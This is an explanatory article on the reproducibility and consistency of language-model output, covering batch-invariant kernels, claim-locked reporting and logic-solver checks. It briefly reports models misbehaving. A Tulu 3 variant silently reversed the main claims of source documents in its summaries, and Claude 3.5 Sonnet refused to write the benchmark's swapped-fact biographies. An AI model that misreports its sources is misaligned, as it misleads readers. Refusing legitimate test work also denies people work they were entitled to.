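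The underlying cause is that a computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

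A language model can give different outputs for the same request because the way a server does the arithmetic depends on how many other people are using it. To save time, the server processes several people's requests together in a batch, and the GPU programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, organise their sums differently for different batch sizes. The kernels add in a fixed order when they get exactly the same job. Thinking Machines Lab showed that the variation in language models therefore doesn't come, as is often claimed, from a GPU doing many calculations in parallel and adding up the results in whatever order they finish.

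*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates this with the sum of four numbers, a, b, c and d. If a request runs alone, the GPU has spare processors, so it may split the sum between two of them and compute (a + b) + (c + d). If four requests arrive together, each processor handles whole requests, so a single processor computes the same sum as ((a + b) + c) + d. Rounding can make the two totals differ slightly.

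This rarely changes which token is chosen, because the most probable token is usually much more probable than the next. *MarginGate* (2026) found that the choice changes when the top two are nearly tied. Each chosen token becomes part of the network's input, so one changed token can change everything after it.

In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen model with 30 billion weights the same 1,319 school maths problems at temperature zero under three levels of server load. The wording of the model's responses changed on 790 problems, and the final answer changed on 33. Accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0% because some answers became right while others became wrong.

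### Making runs repeat exactly

Thinking Machines Lab wrote kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds on the ordinary server and 55 seconds with the first version of the new kernels. An improved version took 42 seconds, still about 60% longer than the ordinary server. Thinking Machines Lab attributed much of the remaining slowdown to attention software that nobody had heavily optimised yet. Some loss of speed is harder to avoid, because a kernel that must use the same method for every batch size can't use the fastest method for each.

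Two popular open-source servers, vLLM and SGLang, soon offered modes based on this idea. LMSYS announced SGLang's version in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found that SGLang's mode processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second when working through large collections of requests. The mode also slowed requests that didn't need exact repetition. With 11 requests running together, the server's total output fell from 931 tokens per second to 415 when one of them needed exact repetition, because all 11 then had to use the slower kernels.

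Researchers have since found several ways to reduce this cost:

- Gond and colleagues let the server write quickly in the ordinary way, then recheck the tokens in groups of a fixed size and redo any that differ. Only users who ask for exact repetition pay for the checks. In the test with 11 requests, this produced 911 tokens per second.
- *MarginGate* checks only the steps where the top two tokens are close. With two models, it had to check about 19% and 15% of steps to make the whole text repeat.
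- Zhao and colleagues fill up every batch with dummy requests so that it always has the same size while the model is writing, and process each user's prompt separately. This handled 15% to 324% more tokens per second than vLLM's mode, but it is wasteful when few people are using the server.
- Xin and colleagues keep the fast kernels but fix in advance which ones the server uses, based on its expected traffic. In November 2026 they reported that this took 4% to 17% longer per token than the ordinary servers. The built-in modes of vLLM and SGLang took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long.

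These tests used different models and hardware, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but the overhead of exact repetition has clearly fallen a lot since 2025. Some developers now build exact repetition in from the start. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, describes kernels whose results repeat exactly in both training and use, with "minimal performance overhead".

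Part of the demand comes from people who train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The software that writes the answers and the software that adjusts the weights often compute slightly different probabilities for the same text, which can ruin the training. Xin and colleagues ran a recipe known to have this problem. With ordinary software, the average score fell from 0.73 to 0.44 between steps 299 and 500. When both programs computed exactly the same probabilities, the score rose to 0.84. Enforcing consistency in the arithmetic may therefore also help people who want to teach it through training.

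### What exact repetition covers

Besides changing the batch size, a server may split a long prompt into pieces or reuse work from an earlier request that began with the same words. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the modes of vLLM and SGLang, each with two kinds of attention kernel, under all of these variations. Three of the four combinations repeated exactly in every test on a Llama model, but all four produced mismatches in every kind of test on a Gemma model. A mode that works for one model can therefore fail for another. Many of these mismatches may not have changed any text, because Qin and colleagues compared the network's raw scores down to the last bit.

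Qin and colleagues then built a server and used software to check a proof that its scores depend only on the prompt and the tokens written so far. The server passed all 5,488 of their comparisons on seven models, and it generated text faster than vLLM's mode but more slowly than SGLang's. The proof relies on some parts that they did not verify, such as the program that translates the kernels into GPU instructions.

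Even a proven guarantee applies only to one model on one setup. Zhao and colleagues exclude other hardware, kernel versions and number formats from their guarantee. Retuning the server for new traffic can change the text that Xin and colleagues' method produces. A customer who needs the same output next year therefore has to keep the whole setup unchanged, which is rarely possible with a model that another company runs.

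Exact repetition guarantees that two runs on the same prompt match, but a paraphrase is a different prompt, and nothing in the arithmetic makes the model answer it the same way. Claude's contradictory answers about the two Indian films were already almost perfectly repeatable. Removing the remaining randomness would most likely have made it contradict itself every time by saying yes to both questions.

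Repetition can even hide gaps in a model's knowledge. Claude gave conflicting dates for *Puratchikkaaran*, which showed that the dates were guesses. A server that repeats exactly at temperature zero would return the same date every time, and a user would have no reason to doubt it.

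## Fixing the claims before the model writes

Many people who want repeatable reports need only the findings, the numbers and the strength of each claim to stay the same, while the wording can vary. One way to achieve this is to use software to fix the content in advance, so that the language model supplies only the wording. Changing the random seed, server or model should then change only the phrasing.

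### Deciding what to say, then how to say it

This idea is much older than large language models. In 1997 Reiter and Dale, in *Building applied natural language generation systems*, divided the work of a text-writing program into separate tasks, from choosing the content to producing grammatical sentences. Sivaprasad, Sundararajan and Howcroft (2026), in *RAG as a collapsed NLG pipeline*, illustrate the approach with SumTime, a program that wrote marine weather forecasts from tables of predicted wind speeds and directions. It worked in three stages:

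1. Document planning chose the content. The program grouped similar readings, picked out the changes in the wind worth reporting and put them in order of time.
2. Microplanning chose the words, such as "backing" for a wind that turns anticlockwise.
3. Surface realisation took care of grammar and punctuation, which gave text such as "S 16–21 backing SSE 21–26 by mid afternoon".

Only the document planning stage determines which claims appear in the forecast. The later stages join sentences or replace a name with "she", operations that "do not change the information content", according to Reiter's 1990s paper *Building Natural Language Generation Systems*.

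A neural network trained to turn data into text merges these stages, choosing the facts, their order and the words all at once, so a developer can't inspect or fix one of these choices separately. Many developers now use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. Sivaprasad and colleagues argue that this only partly restores document planning, because the search may return the wrong passage and the model's output may contradict the right one.

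Hand-written rules give developers complete control over a text and make the program easy to test, but writing them for a large system takes a lot of work. Reiter's textbook *Natural Language Generation* (2025) mentions a compromise in which rules extract the insights from the data and a neural model puts them into words. In a 2023 blog post, *building NLG systems*, Reiter wrote that every practitioner consulted on the question recommended a similar approach, with the insights worked out outside the language model.

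Content and wording can't be fully separated, though. Reiter, Sripada and colleagues (2005), in *Choosing Words in Computer-Generated Weather Forecasts*, found that human forecasters sometimes meant different things by the same word. The researchers gave SumTime fixed rules that avoided such words, and forecast users preferred its texts to the human ones, partly for this reason. In a scientific report, "is associated with" and "causes" can accompany the same numbers but make very different claims. Software meant to fix the content therefore has to control some of the wording too.

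### Claim-locked reporting, step by step

Fan and colleagues designed a modern version of this approach, called claim-locked reporting, for statistical results. They illustrate it with a study of 428 people, 248 with obesity and 180 of normal weight. Brain scans measured how closely activity in each pair of brain regions rose and fell together, and the analysis tested whether this differed between the two groups. Of the 30,135 pairs among 246 regions, 10,041 differed significantly after a correction for the large number of tests. When the analysis also adjusted for body mass index (BMI), only 8 did.

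The drop is so large because BMI defines the groups. People with a BMI of 30 or more counted as obese, and people below 25 as normal weight. Adjusting for BMI shows that the label "obese" predicts almost nothing that the exact BMI does not. A report that gave only the figure of 10,041 would be correct but could suggest that obesity has an effect separate from BMI. Fan and colleagues use the example to test reporting methods and do not present it as a discovery about obesity.

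Their system turns these results into a report in six steps:

1. An ordinary statistical analysis produces the evidence record, which contains only finished results. The language model never calculates anything.
2. A program called the claim builder turns the record into a claim ledger. It creates a claim only if every required part points to a result in the record. Here it creates one claim that covers both counts, so the report cannot give 10,041 without 8.
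3. The risk auditor compares each claim with a fixed list of known problems in the field. It notices that BMI both defines the groups and appears in the adjustment, and it attaches a warning to the claim.
4. The policy controller acts on the warning. It can lower the strength of language allowed for a claim, or ban the claim altogether, but it can never raise the strength. It also writes instructions for the language model.
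5. The renderer, which is ordinary code, prints the numbers, tables and directions straight from the ledger.
6. The language model writes short paragraphs to connect the printed material. If its output lacks a required section, the system produces no report at all.

After the fourth step, the ledger entry contains the following information.

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Results of the analysis before and after adjustment for BMI |
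| Numbers | 10,041 connections before, 8 after, a fall of 99.9% |
| Direction | The effect disappears after adjustment |
| Warning | The adjusting variable also defines the groups |
| Allowed strength | Cautious |
| Forbidden phrases | "independent obesity effect", "obesity-specific mechanism" |

The numbers and the printed direction are under a hard constraint because the model cannot change them. The limits on language are weaker. Fan and colleagues call the list of forbidden phrases a hard constraint, but the model receives it as an instruction, and they describe no step that deletes sentences containing those phrases.

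### Two experiments

Fan and colleagues compared claim-locked reporting with six other methods, all of which received the same evidence. In four of them, the model wrote the whole report: freely, with instructions to be faithful, within a fixed output schema, or from labelled blocks of evidence that it had to cite. In the fifth, a checker revised the finished text. In the sixth, the model chose the findings and numbers, and software inserted them into template sentences.

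The imaging experiment used the study of 428 people and a public dataset of 712. Two models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each wrote five reports per dataset, for a total of 20 per method. The experiment measured reproducibility between two reports by dividing the count of numbers that appear in both by the count that appear in either. If two reports contain three numbers each and share two of them, they score 2/4, or 50%.

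The other experiment used 200 published clinical trials in which a treatment had significantly raised or lowered some outcome. Each method produced 800 short summaries. For 30 of the trials, a reviewer judged whether each summary gave the right direction, without knowing which method had produced it. The last column shows the share of summaries that reversed the direction, counting only those that stated one clearly.

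| Method | Same numbers, imaging reports | Same numbers, trial summaries | Direction reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free writing | 32.3% | 74.7% | 12.0% |
| Instructions to be faithful | 26.0% | 85.9% | 8.9% |
| Fixed output schema | 22.0% | 90.0% | 11.2% |
| Labelled evidence | 24.1% | 73.2% | 5.6% |
| Checker after writing | 15.2% | 74.8% | 10.1% |
| Template filled by the model | 61.1% | 79.5% | 14.3% |
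| Locked claims | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

The imaging reports were less reproducible with the checker than with free writing, because its revisions added new material to a draft that already varied. The schema did not make them more reproducible either, because the model still decides what goes into the fields.

Locked claims were bound to score well on reproducibility, because software prints the same numbers whenever it is given the same ledger. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this and emphasise the gap of 37.4 percentage points over the template, which also prints its numbers with ordinary code. The gap measures how much variation came from letting the model choose the findings. The benefit is clear, but its size is uncertain because the gap's 95% confidence interval runs from 15.1 to 59.7 points.

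They also switched on the parts of the system one at a time. When the model received the ledger but wrote the numbers itself, reproducibility in the imaging reports was 85.0%. Adding the renderer raised it to 98.0%, and adding the risk auditor and policy controller brought it to 98.5%. Most of the gain over the template therefore came from deciding in advance which claims to report.

The auditor and controller mattered more for the strength of the language. Imaging reports averaged 2.25 sentences that used words such as "causal" or "conclusive" without a hedge when written with the template, 1.40 with the ledger and renderer, and 0.75 with the full system. Four reviewers who did not know which method had produced each text ranked free writing, the template and locked claims in the same order. The instructions clearly helped, but a rule the model could not break would have brought the count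 to zero.

Locking the claims also saved time because the model had less to read and write. With DeepSeek as the writer, an imaging report typically took 77 seconds with locked claims, 112 with free writing, and 295 with the version that used a checker.

### Wrong directions and a low score

The template reversed the direction of the treatment's effect in 17 of the 119 summaries that stated a direction, more often than any other method. Software printed the template's sentences, but a sentence with the correct number is still wrong if the model misread whether the treatment raised or lowered the outcome.

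With locked claims, none of 116 summaries reversed the direction of the result, and four more were unclear. This result also depends heavily on the design, because the people who built the trial dataset had already labelled each direction and the system copied the label into the ledger. The audit shows that the model preserves a correct label when it writes, but not that software could find the direction in a new paper. Fan and colleagues also left out trials with no significant difference. Reporting those would require a neutral ledger entry that forbids any suggestion that the treatment worked.

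Claim-locked reporting came last on FActScore, a common measure that splits a text into small facts and calculates the share that a source supports. It scored 0.552 on the 30 trials, while the other methods scored between 0.770 and 0.856.

Fan and colleagues explain that FActScore gives higher scores to text whose words match the source and does not directly test whether the direction of a change is right. In one trial, an outcome rose from 2.77 to 5.76. The locked summary reported this correctly by giving both numbers, but it scored 0 because it did not use the words that FActScore checks for. In another trial, an outcome fell, but a freely written summary reported a rise and scored a perfect 1 because its numbers all appeared in the source.

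These examples show that FActScore can fail in both directions, but two cases cannot explain the whole gap. The gap may also exist because the locked summaries contained many harmless numbers missing from the short source passage. An automatic check flagged 181 such summaries out of 800. The researchers inspected these by hand and found no invented results, whereas 2.5% of the template's summaries and 5.9% of the freely written ones contained some.

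### Letting the model choose, then checking

Some systems let the model choose its claims and check them before the user sees them. *VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) tested one such system on explanations of credit card recommendations. The model writes each claim with a list of the evidence, names and numbers it uses. Software compares the list with the data and removes any claim that fails. On the first attempt, 47.9% of the claims from Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed, as did 80.3% of those from the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

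The software rejected many claims that were not false. The most common problem was citing the wrong type of evidence, and the software also rejected "2400.0" when the data had "2400.00". It can miss errors too, because it checks only the items the model lists, so a wrong number that the model writes but does not list reaches the user. Gupta therefore guarantees only that the listed items are correct.

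In *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, Solatorio (2025) proposes a narrower check that removes nothing. The model tags each number with the record it came from, and the program that displays the text adds a mark if the number matches the record. Suppose the official figure for economic growth in the Philippines is 5.7%. A tagged 5.7 gets the mark, and so does a tagged 6 if the rules allow rounding to whole numbers. An untagged 5.7 gets no mark, even though it is correct. The model cannot fake a mark, because the display program adds it.

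Unlike a ledger, both designs let a model write things that nobody planned for. But they can't ensure that two reports contain the same findings, because the model still chooses what to mention.

### Training a model to keep to a list of claims

A developer can also give the model a list of claims and train it to keep to them. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models keep to such a list, using 1,211 writing tasks. In six of the eight sets of tasks, such as writing a biography, the text had to include every claim on the list and no others. In the other two, such as summarising a news article, it could leave claims out but not add any.

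Another model splits the finished text into claims and compares them with the list. Precision, P, is the share of claims in the text that are on the list, and recall, R, is the share of claims on the list that are in the text. The main score combines the two:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

He and colleagues tested several leading models, including GPT-4o. On tasks that required the text to include every claim, GPT-4o had an average F1 of 90.5%, but only 27.9% of its texts were perfect. They describe this as hallucination in over 70% of outputs, though that figure includes texts that only left something out. On tasks that allowed omissions, about a third of GPT-4o's texts contained something unsupported.

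He and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, in two stages. They first fine-tuned it on existing good answers, each paired with a list of the claims it contained. For the second stage, they randomly removed some claims from each list and had the model write a new answer from the shorter list. The original answer is better for the full list because the new one leaves claims out, while the new answer is better for the shorter list because the original includes the removed claims. Preference tuning on such pairs teaches the model that the right answer depends on the list, and nobody has to judge the answers by hand.

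The average F1 rose from 69.1% to 81.9% after the first stage and 91.0% after the second, slightly above the much larger GPT-4o. The share of perfect texts rose from 3.7% to 28.0%.

The trained model was also useful when nobody had prepared a clean list. On ambiguous questions answered from retrieved Wikipedia passages, it gave 61.5% of the expected answers, compared with 52.5% for the original Llama. A claim ledger for such questions would be hard to build because they can be about anything.

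Newer models still have this problem. In *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, Santillana (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to explain decisions in Formula 1 races from the race data. Between 80% and 90% of their claims were correct, but the models covered only 42% to 84% of the relevant facts, depending on the model and language. When Santillana told five of the models to include every fact, their average coverage fell from 60% to 47%.

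Small models that Santillana fine-tuned for the task reached an F1 of about 98%. They had learned to reproduce text that a program produced by filling in templates with the data, and Santillana warns that they may do worse on other kinds of text. For reports that always follow the same templates, a developer could use the program instead.

### When the claims conflict with what the model has learned

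In one task, He and colleagues asked models to write biographies that swapped the facts of two famous people, such as one describing Oscar Wilde as a pioneer of quantum mechanics. The original Llama had an F1 of 23.7% and the trained version had 81.0%, but only 3.6% of the trained version's texts were perfect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.0%, largely because it refused to write false biographies.

Other training can make a model less faithful to its source. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarise documents whose main claim conflicted with what the models had learned. On documents about health misinformation, social bias and similar topics, one version of Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion weights, silently reversed the claim in 6.2% of summaries before preference tuning and 46.9% after it. The same kind of tuning made a model more faithful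 in the work by He and colleagues, so the outcome depends on which responses the training rewards. A developer who trains a model to respect its sources would need to test it again after any later training.

A renderer prints what is in the ledger even when it conflicts with what a model has learned. This protects surprising results, which are often the ones a scientist most wants to report correctly, but the renderer will print a false result just as reliably.

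### What each approach takes for granted

Both approaches assume that someone has already found the right claims, which is the hardest part of the work. The method from He and colleagues requires a list that has no contradictions and includes enough relevant claims to answer the request. The method from Fan and colleagues requires a finished statistical analysis. If that analysis used the wrong data or adjusted for the wrong variable, every report will repeat the same error.

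He and colleagues' model accepts claims written as ordinary sentences on any subject, whereas claim-locked reporting requires a developer to build three things for each new field: a schema for the claims, a list of the things they can be about, and rules for spotting risks. Hand-written rules have long had this drawback, although the language model removes the need for rules about grammar and style. The effort makes sense for a laboratory that produces hundreds of similar reports, but probably not for someone who needs a single summary.

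Nobody has shown how much of the gap a trained model could close. Fan and colleagues compared their system only with models not specially trained for the task, and He and colleagues did not measure whether their model gives the same numbers from run to run. The two methods could also work together. The ledger does not fully control the connecting prose in a locked report, and a model trained to stay within a list of claims might write that prose with fewer overstatements.

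In the ledger for the imaging reports, a language model helps label how well published research supports a claim. This label sets the strongest language allowed at the start. It stays fixed while the reports are written, so a mistake affects all of them. If the label is too generous, the policy controller can lower the limit, but only if one of its rules applies. Nothing in the system can correct a label that is too strict, because the controller never raises a limit. Fan and colleagues suggest that experts should set or check these labels in future.

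The ledger also excludes anything its designers did not foresee. A person reading the imaging results might notice an odd pattern in one part of the brain and mention it, but a locked report can include it only if someone has already defined a type of claim for such patterns. Systems that choose from a fixed set of labels are even more limited, because their wording is fixed too.

Finally, the risk auditor checks claims one at a time. Two claims that each have evidence may still contradict each other, for instance because they come from different analyses of the same data. Both would enter the report unless a rule for one of them happened to cover the conflict.

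## Checking answers against each other with a logic solver

A logic solver can find contradictions that checking one claim at a time would miss. Software outside the model collects a batch of answers and the rules that connect them, and the solver looks for the set of changes with the lowest total penalty that makes the answers and rules consistent. The model's weights stay the same, so the method works with any model that gives answers and some measure of its confidence in them.

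### How the solver chooses

Suppose a model answers yes when asked if a dolphin is a mammal, yes when asked if it is a fish, and no when asked if it has gills. These answers break two rules, that a mammal is not a fish and that a fish has gills.

Changing an answer has a cost, which depends on the model's confidence in it, and breaking a rule has a cost too. The solver looks for the combination of answers with the lowest total:

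total cost = Σ cᵢ (over the changed answers) + Σ wⱼ (over the broken rules)

where cᵢ is the model's confidence in answer i and wⱼ is the weight of rule j. Computer scientists call this problem weighted MaxSAT, short for "maximum satisfiability".

The table shows every combination, with invented numbers. Breaking the first rule carries a penalty of 1.0, and breaking the second carries a penalty of 0.8. In case A, the model's confidence is 0.9 for "mammal", 0.6 for "fish" and 0.7 for "no gills". In case B, it gives the same answers with confidences of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.3.

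| Mammal | Fish | Gills | Rules broken | Cost in case A | Cost in case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no (the model's answers) | both | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| yes | yes | yes | first | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| yes | no | no (the truth) | none | **0.6** | 0.9 |
| yes | no | yes | none | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| no | yes | no | second | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| no | yes | yes | none | 1.6 | **0.8** |
| no | no | no | none | 1.5 | 1.4 |
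| no | no | yes | none | 2.2 | 1.7 |

In case A, the solver changes only the answer about fish, which makes all three answers correct. In case B, it changes two true answers to keep a false one, so the dolphin is classified as a fish with gills. Both rules are true and both results are logically consistent, so the solver goes wrong in case B only because the model was most confident in its false answer.

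Five of the eight combinations break no rule, including the one in which every answer is no, so a system could become perfectly consistent by denying every statement.

A rule with an infinite penalty is a hard constraint. If the penalty is finite, the solver breaks the rule whenever keeping it would lead to a higher total penalty. The research systems described next give most of their rules finite penalties, so their consistency is high but below 100%.

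### Where the rules come from

In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) tried this method on questions about 85 animals and plants. They took 2,612 rules from public databases of everyday facts and word meanings and checked many by hand. One rule was that a dog has a tail, and another was that nothing is both a bird and a fish. Their software stored answers from the question-answering model Macaw and reran the solver after each new batch.

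Macaw answered yes too often. It answered yes to about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it answered yes to were true. For example, it answered yes to the claim that a poodle is a bathroom. The solver raised its F1, the score that combines these two percentages, from 69.3% to 85.8%. Consistency, measured as how often stored answers that met a rule's condition also agreed with its conclusion, reached about 95%.

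In one case, Macaw had answered that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate. The solver correctly dropped "vertebrate", because dropping "plant" would have conflicted with other answers, such as that a pine is a tree. In another case, Macaw had correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but also that rats have tails and catch mice. Several weak rules linked such facts to cats. Together they outweighed a strong rule against a rat being a cat, so the solver changed the answer to "a rat is a cat".

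Some of the weak rules existed to stop the solver from denying everything. They went from a property to the things that have it, for example from having a tail to being a dog, a cat or another animal on a list. These rules probably contributed to the mistake about rats, since any list of animals with tails is likely to be incomplete.

Gathering rules by hand is slow. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) introduces ConCoRD, a system that uses a second model to estimate the rules instead. The second model reads two statements and judges whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In the paper's example, the first model gives Tbilisi as its most likely answer for the capital of both Georgia and Afghanistan. The second model detects the conflict, and the solver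 changes the answer for Afghanistan to the first model's next choice, Kabul.

On the questions about animals and plants, ConCoRD raised the F1 of a Macaw model from 83.1% to 91.4%. It reached only 86.2% with the hand-gathered rules in place of the estimated links. The starting score was higher than in the 2021 experiment, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that estimating links and discarding the doubtful ones may work better than sticking to fixed rules. This makes sense for everyday facts, because rules about them usually have exceptions. But the best second model and the best balance between trusting the answers and trusting the links differed from task to task.

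*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) introduced REFLEX, a system that gets the rules from the model as well. REFLEX asks the model why each possible answer to a question might be true, then asks for reasons behind those reasons. It also asks the model whether each statement is true and whether each step of the argument holds. It then passes the results, more than 350 statements and 80 rules per question, to the solver.

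They tested REFLEX on three sets of multiple-choice questions, using a model with 11 billion weights.

| Questions | Consistency without REFLEX | Consistency with REFLEX | Accuracy without REFLEX | Accuracy with REFLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 87.0% | 96.1% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| OBQA | 88.2% | 95.9% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 85.7% | 96.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

REFLEX raised consistency by 8 to 11 percentage points but barely changed accuracy. Accuracy had risen a lot in the 2021 experiment, most likely because the hand-gathered rules added knowledge from outside the model. In REFLEX, the answers and the rules come from the same model, so they can share a mistake.

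One question was which type of water reservoir could always provide fresh water. The model correctly rejected river deltas. But it also accepted with high confidence that a river delta is a reservoir and that a reservoir could always provide fresh water, both of which the researchers count as false. The solver kept those two answers and reversed the correct one, as in case B of the dolphin example.

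Kassner and colleagues examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong. They attributed about 30% of the errors to false answers that the solver failed to correct and another 30% to missing rules. For instance, REFLEX answered that a person cannot survive losing a lung, because it never produced the rule that people can live with one lung. REFLEX does show which statements led to its answer, so a person can find the faulty one.

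### Amazon's automated reasoning checks

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a service that uses a solver to compare a model's response with a client's written rules. AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) demonstrates it with a mortgage lender. The lender uploads its policy document, and the service turns the text into variables, such as the credit score and the down payment, and logical rules that connect them. When a chatbot answers a customer, the service translates the answer into the same variables and checks it against the rules. It labels the answer valid if it follows from the rules, invalid if it contradicts them, and "satisfiable" if it could be true or false depending on unstated information.

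The service can keep a chatbot's answers consistent without comparing them with each other. If the rules contain no contradictions and the service translates both answers correctly, two valid answers about the same applicant cannot contradict each other. Answers that are only satisfiable can still conflict, because each may depend on a different assumption.

*VERAFI* (2025), a paper on checking financial answers, traces the service to research in which language models translate written rules into a standard format for solvers.

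The advertised accuracy is hard to interpret. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) cites "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) still gives a figure of up to 99%. The 2025 launch post does not describe the test behind it. If the figure means that the service recognises 99% of correct responses, it does not measure how many wrong ones also pass, which matters more to a lender worried about false promises. The figure is also a measured rate, and "up to" suggests it was lower in some tests.

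AWS's user guide describes the checks more cautiously than the announcements do. *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains that a valid result covers only the parts of the text that the policy's variables capture. In its example, a student claims the right to submit homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If the policy has a variable for having a note but none for whether the note is real, the service may judge the claim valid.

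### The gap between a sentence and its formula

The main objection to these systems is that the solver's guarantee covers only the formulas, not the sentences that users read. If a language model mistranslates 3% of responses into formulas, the solver will check those formulas correctly, but they won't match the meaning of the original responses.

When a checker that uses a logic solver makes a mistake, the solver is rarely the cause. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) describes a checker that combines a solver with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to decide whether a text follows its instructions. The checker made 41 errors. It wrongly passed 23 texts because GPT-4.1 altered them while handing them over for checking. It wrongly failed 18 texts, 12 of them because GPT-4.1 misjudged a requirement about meaning. The other six errors also came from steps that rely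 on language models. The checker still made far fewer errors than the methods it was compared with, so a solver can be useful even when it guarantees little about the original text.

Mathematical proofs should be among the easiest texts to translate into a formal language, because mathematicians already write precisely. *LeanSide* (2026) translates students' proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Of the 56 proofs that experts judged fully correct, the system marked 11 as containing an error. Lean's checker is very reliable, so these mistakes most likely arose in the steps before it.

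A mistranslation can also make a wrong result look proven. *FCP* (2026) has language models translate written requirements into logic and asks the author to clarify phrases that the models interpret differently. In one task, the author's answer also changed the meaning of another requirement, which the system had not flagged. The system then certified three violations of that requirement as correct. The researchers added a step that tries alternative answers, which removed the three false certificates but also held back 12 of 87 true ones. A refined version held back only three true ones. The researchers designed both versions after seeing the failure and tested them on the same tasks, so the method may do worse on new tasks.

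REFLEX has the same weakness at a different step. It works with ordinary sentences, but a model decides which ones imply which. From "Some animals catch their prey with trickery" and the fact that a spider is an animal, the model derived the rule that spiders catch their prey with trickery. This inference is invalid because "some animals" may not include spiders. The solver can't detect the error because it receives only the rule and a confidence score.

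*Certified Correctness in Neural Constraint Reasoning Requires Symbolic Integration* (2026) defends solvers against a related objection, that good enough language models could replace them. It argues that when a language model translates and a solver makes the final check, nothing unproven is accepted, but a language model making the final check will sometimes accept errors. It cites a system that solved 95% of miniF2F, a set of competition mathematics problems, with Lean checking every accepted step.

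This argument holds for proofs, but miniF2F's problems are already written in formal languages, so nobody has to translate the question. A chatbot's users write in English, and a solver cannot check whether a formula means the same as an English sentence. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) describes the resulting choice between solvers, which give rigorous feedback on only part of the problem, and language models, which can assess the whole meaning but guarantee nothing.

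Some researchers limit their claims for this reason. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) presents a way to check computer programs in which a proven tool accepts or rejects each proof, but it declines to call the whole process verification because some of the translations have no formal proof.

### Finding the right answers to compare

A solver can only compare the answers it receives. Choosing which answers to compare was easy in the three research systems, because they handled questions about one animal, one picture or one multiple-choice problem at a time. A chatbot with a million stored answers has about 500 billion pairs that might conflict. Software could search for stored answers on similar subjects, but it would miss some related answers that use different words.

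Comparing answers in pairs can miss some contradictions. Suppose a model answers that film A came out before film B, that B came out before C, and that C came out before A. Any two of these answers can be true together, but all three cannot. ConCoRD looks for links between two statements at a time, so it could miss this contradiction. REFLEX allows rules with several conditions, so it could catch the contradiction if the model produces the right rule.

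Each added statement doubles the number of combinations of true and false, so a question with 350 statements has 2³⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁰⁵. Modern solvers rule out most of these without trying them, and REFLEX gets an exact solution for each question. But no known method is fast for every problem of this kind. In practice, the language model probably adds more delay than the solver, because REFLEX has to ask it about every statement and rule.

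Contradictions are even harder to detect in richer kinds of logic. A computer could in principle check a fixed list of true-or-false statements by trying every combination of truth values. But Mohsin and colleagues note that when rules can make general statements about unlimited collections, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a set of rules contains a contradiction.

Commercial systems deal with this by setting limits. AWS warns that its service may return "TOO_COMPLEX" for policies with too many variables or rules that involve exponents. Each extra variable also adds delay. The service can check only complete responses, so if an answer must be checked before the user sees it, the chatbot cannot show it word by word as the model writes it.

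### Narrow domains and written rules

People who favour solvers can reply that many useful applications avoid most of these problems. If applicants enter their credit score and income in a form, no language model has to interpret them. A lawyer can check each formula against the lender's rules and approve it. If the chatbot picks its decision from a fixed list, every step from the form to the decision uses exact values, and a solver can guarantee that the decision follows the rules. The solver cannot check whether an applicant entered the right income.

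Such systems give up flexibility in return. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) describes the same trade-off in translating English into a formal logic about time. Templates are reliable but can express less, while neural networks handle more varied language without guaranteeing a correct translation.

The reply is strongest when the rules determine what is true. A lender's policy determines who qualifies for its mortgages, so an answer that contradicts the policy is wrong. Rules about animals only describe what is usual, and combining enough of them can lead to the conclusion that a rat is a cat. Written rules therefore suit tax, insurance and company policy better than general knowledge.

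Even a clear policy takes work to formalise. AWS generates a report linking each rule to its source sentence and lets customers write test questions with known answers. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) acknowledges that the results depend on how well a customer defines the policy, and introduces tools for improving it. If a customer skips this work, the solver may check answers against the wrong rules.

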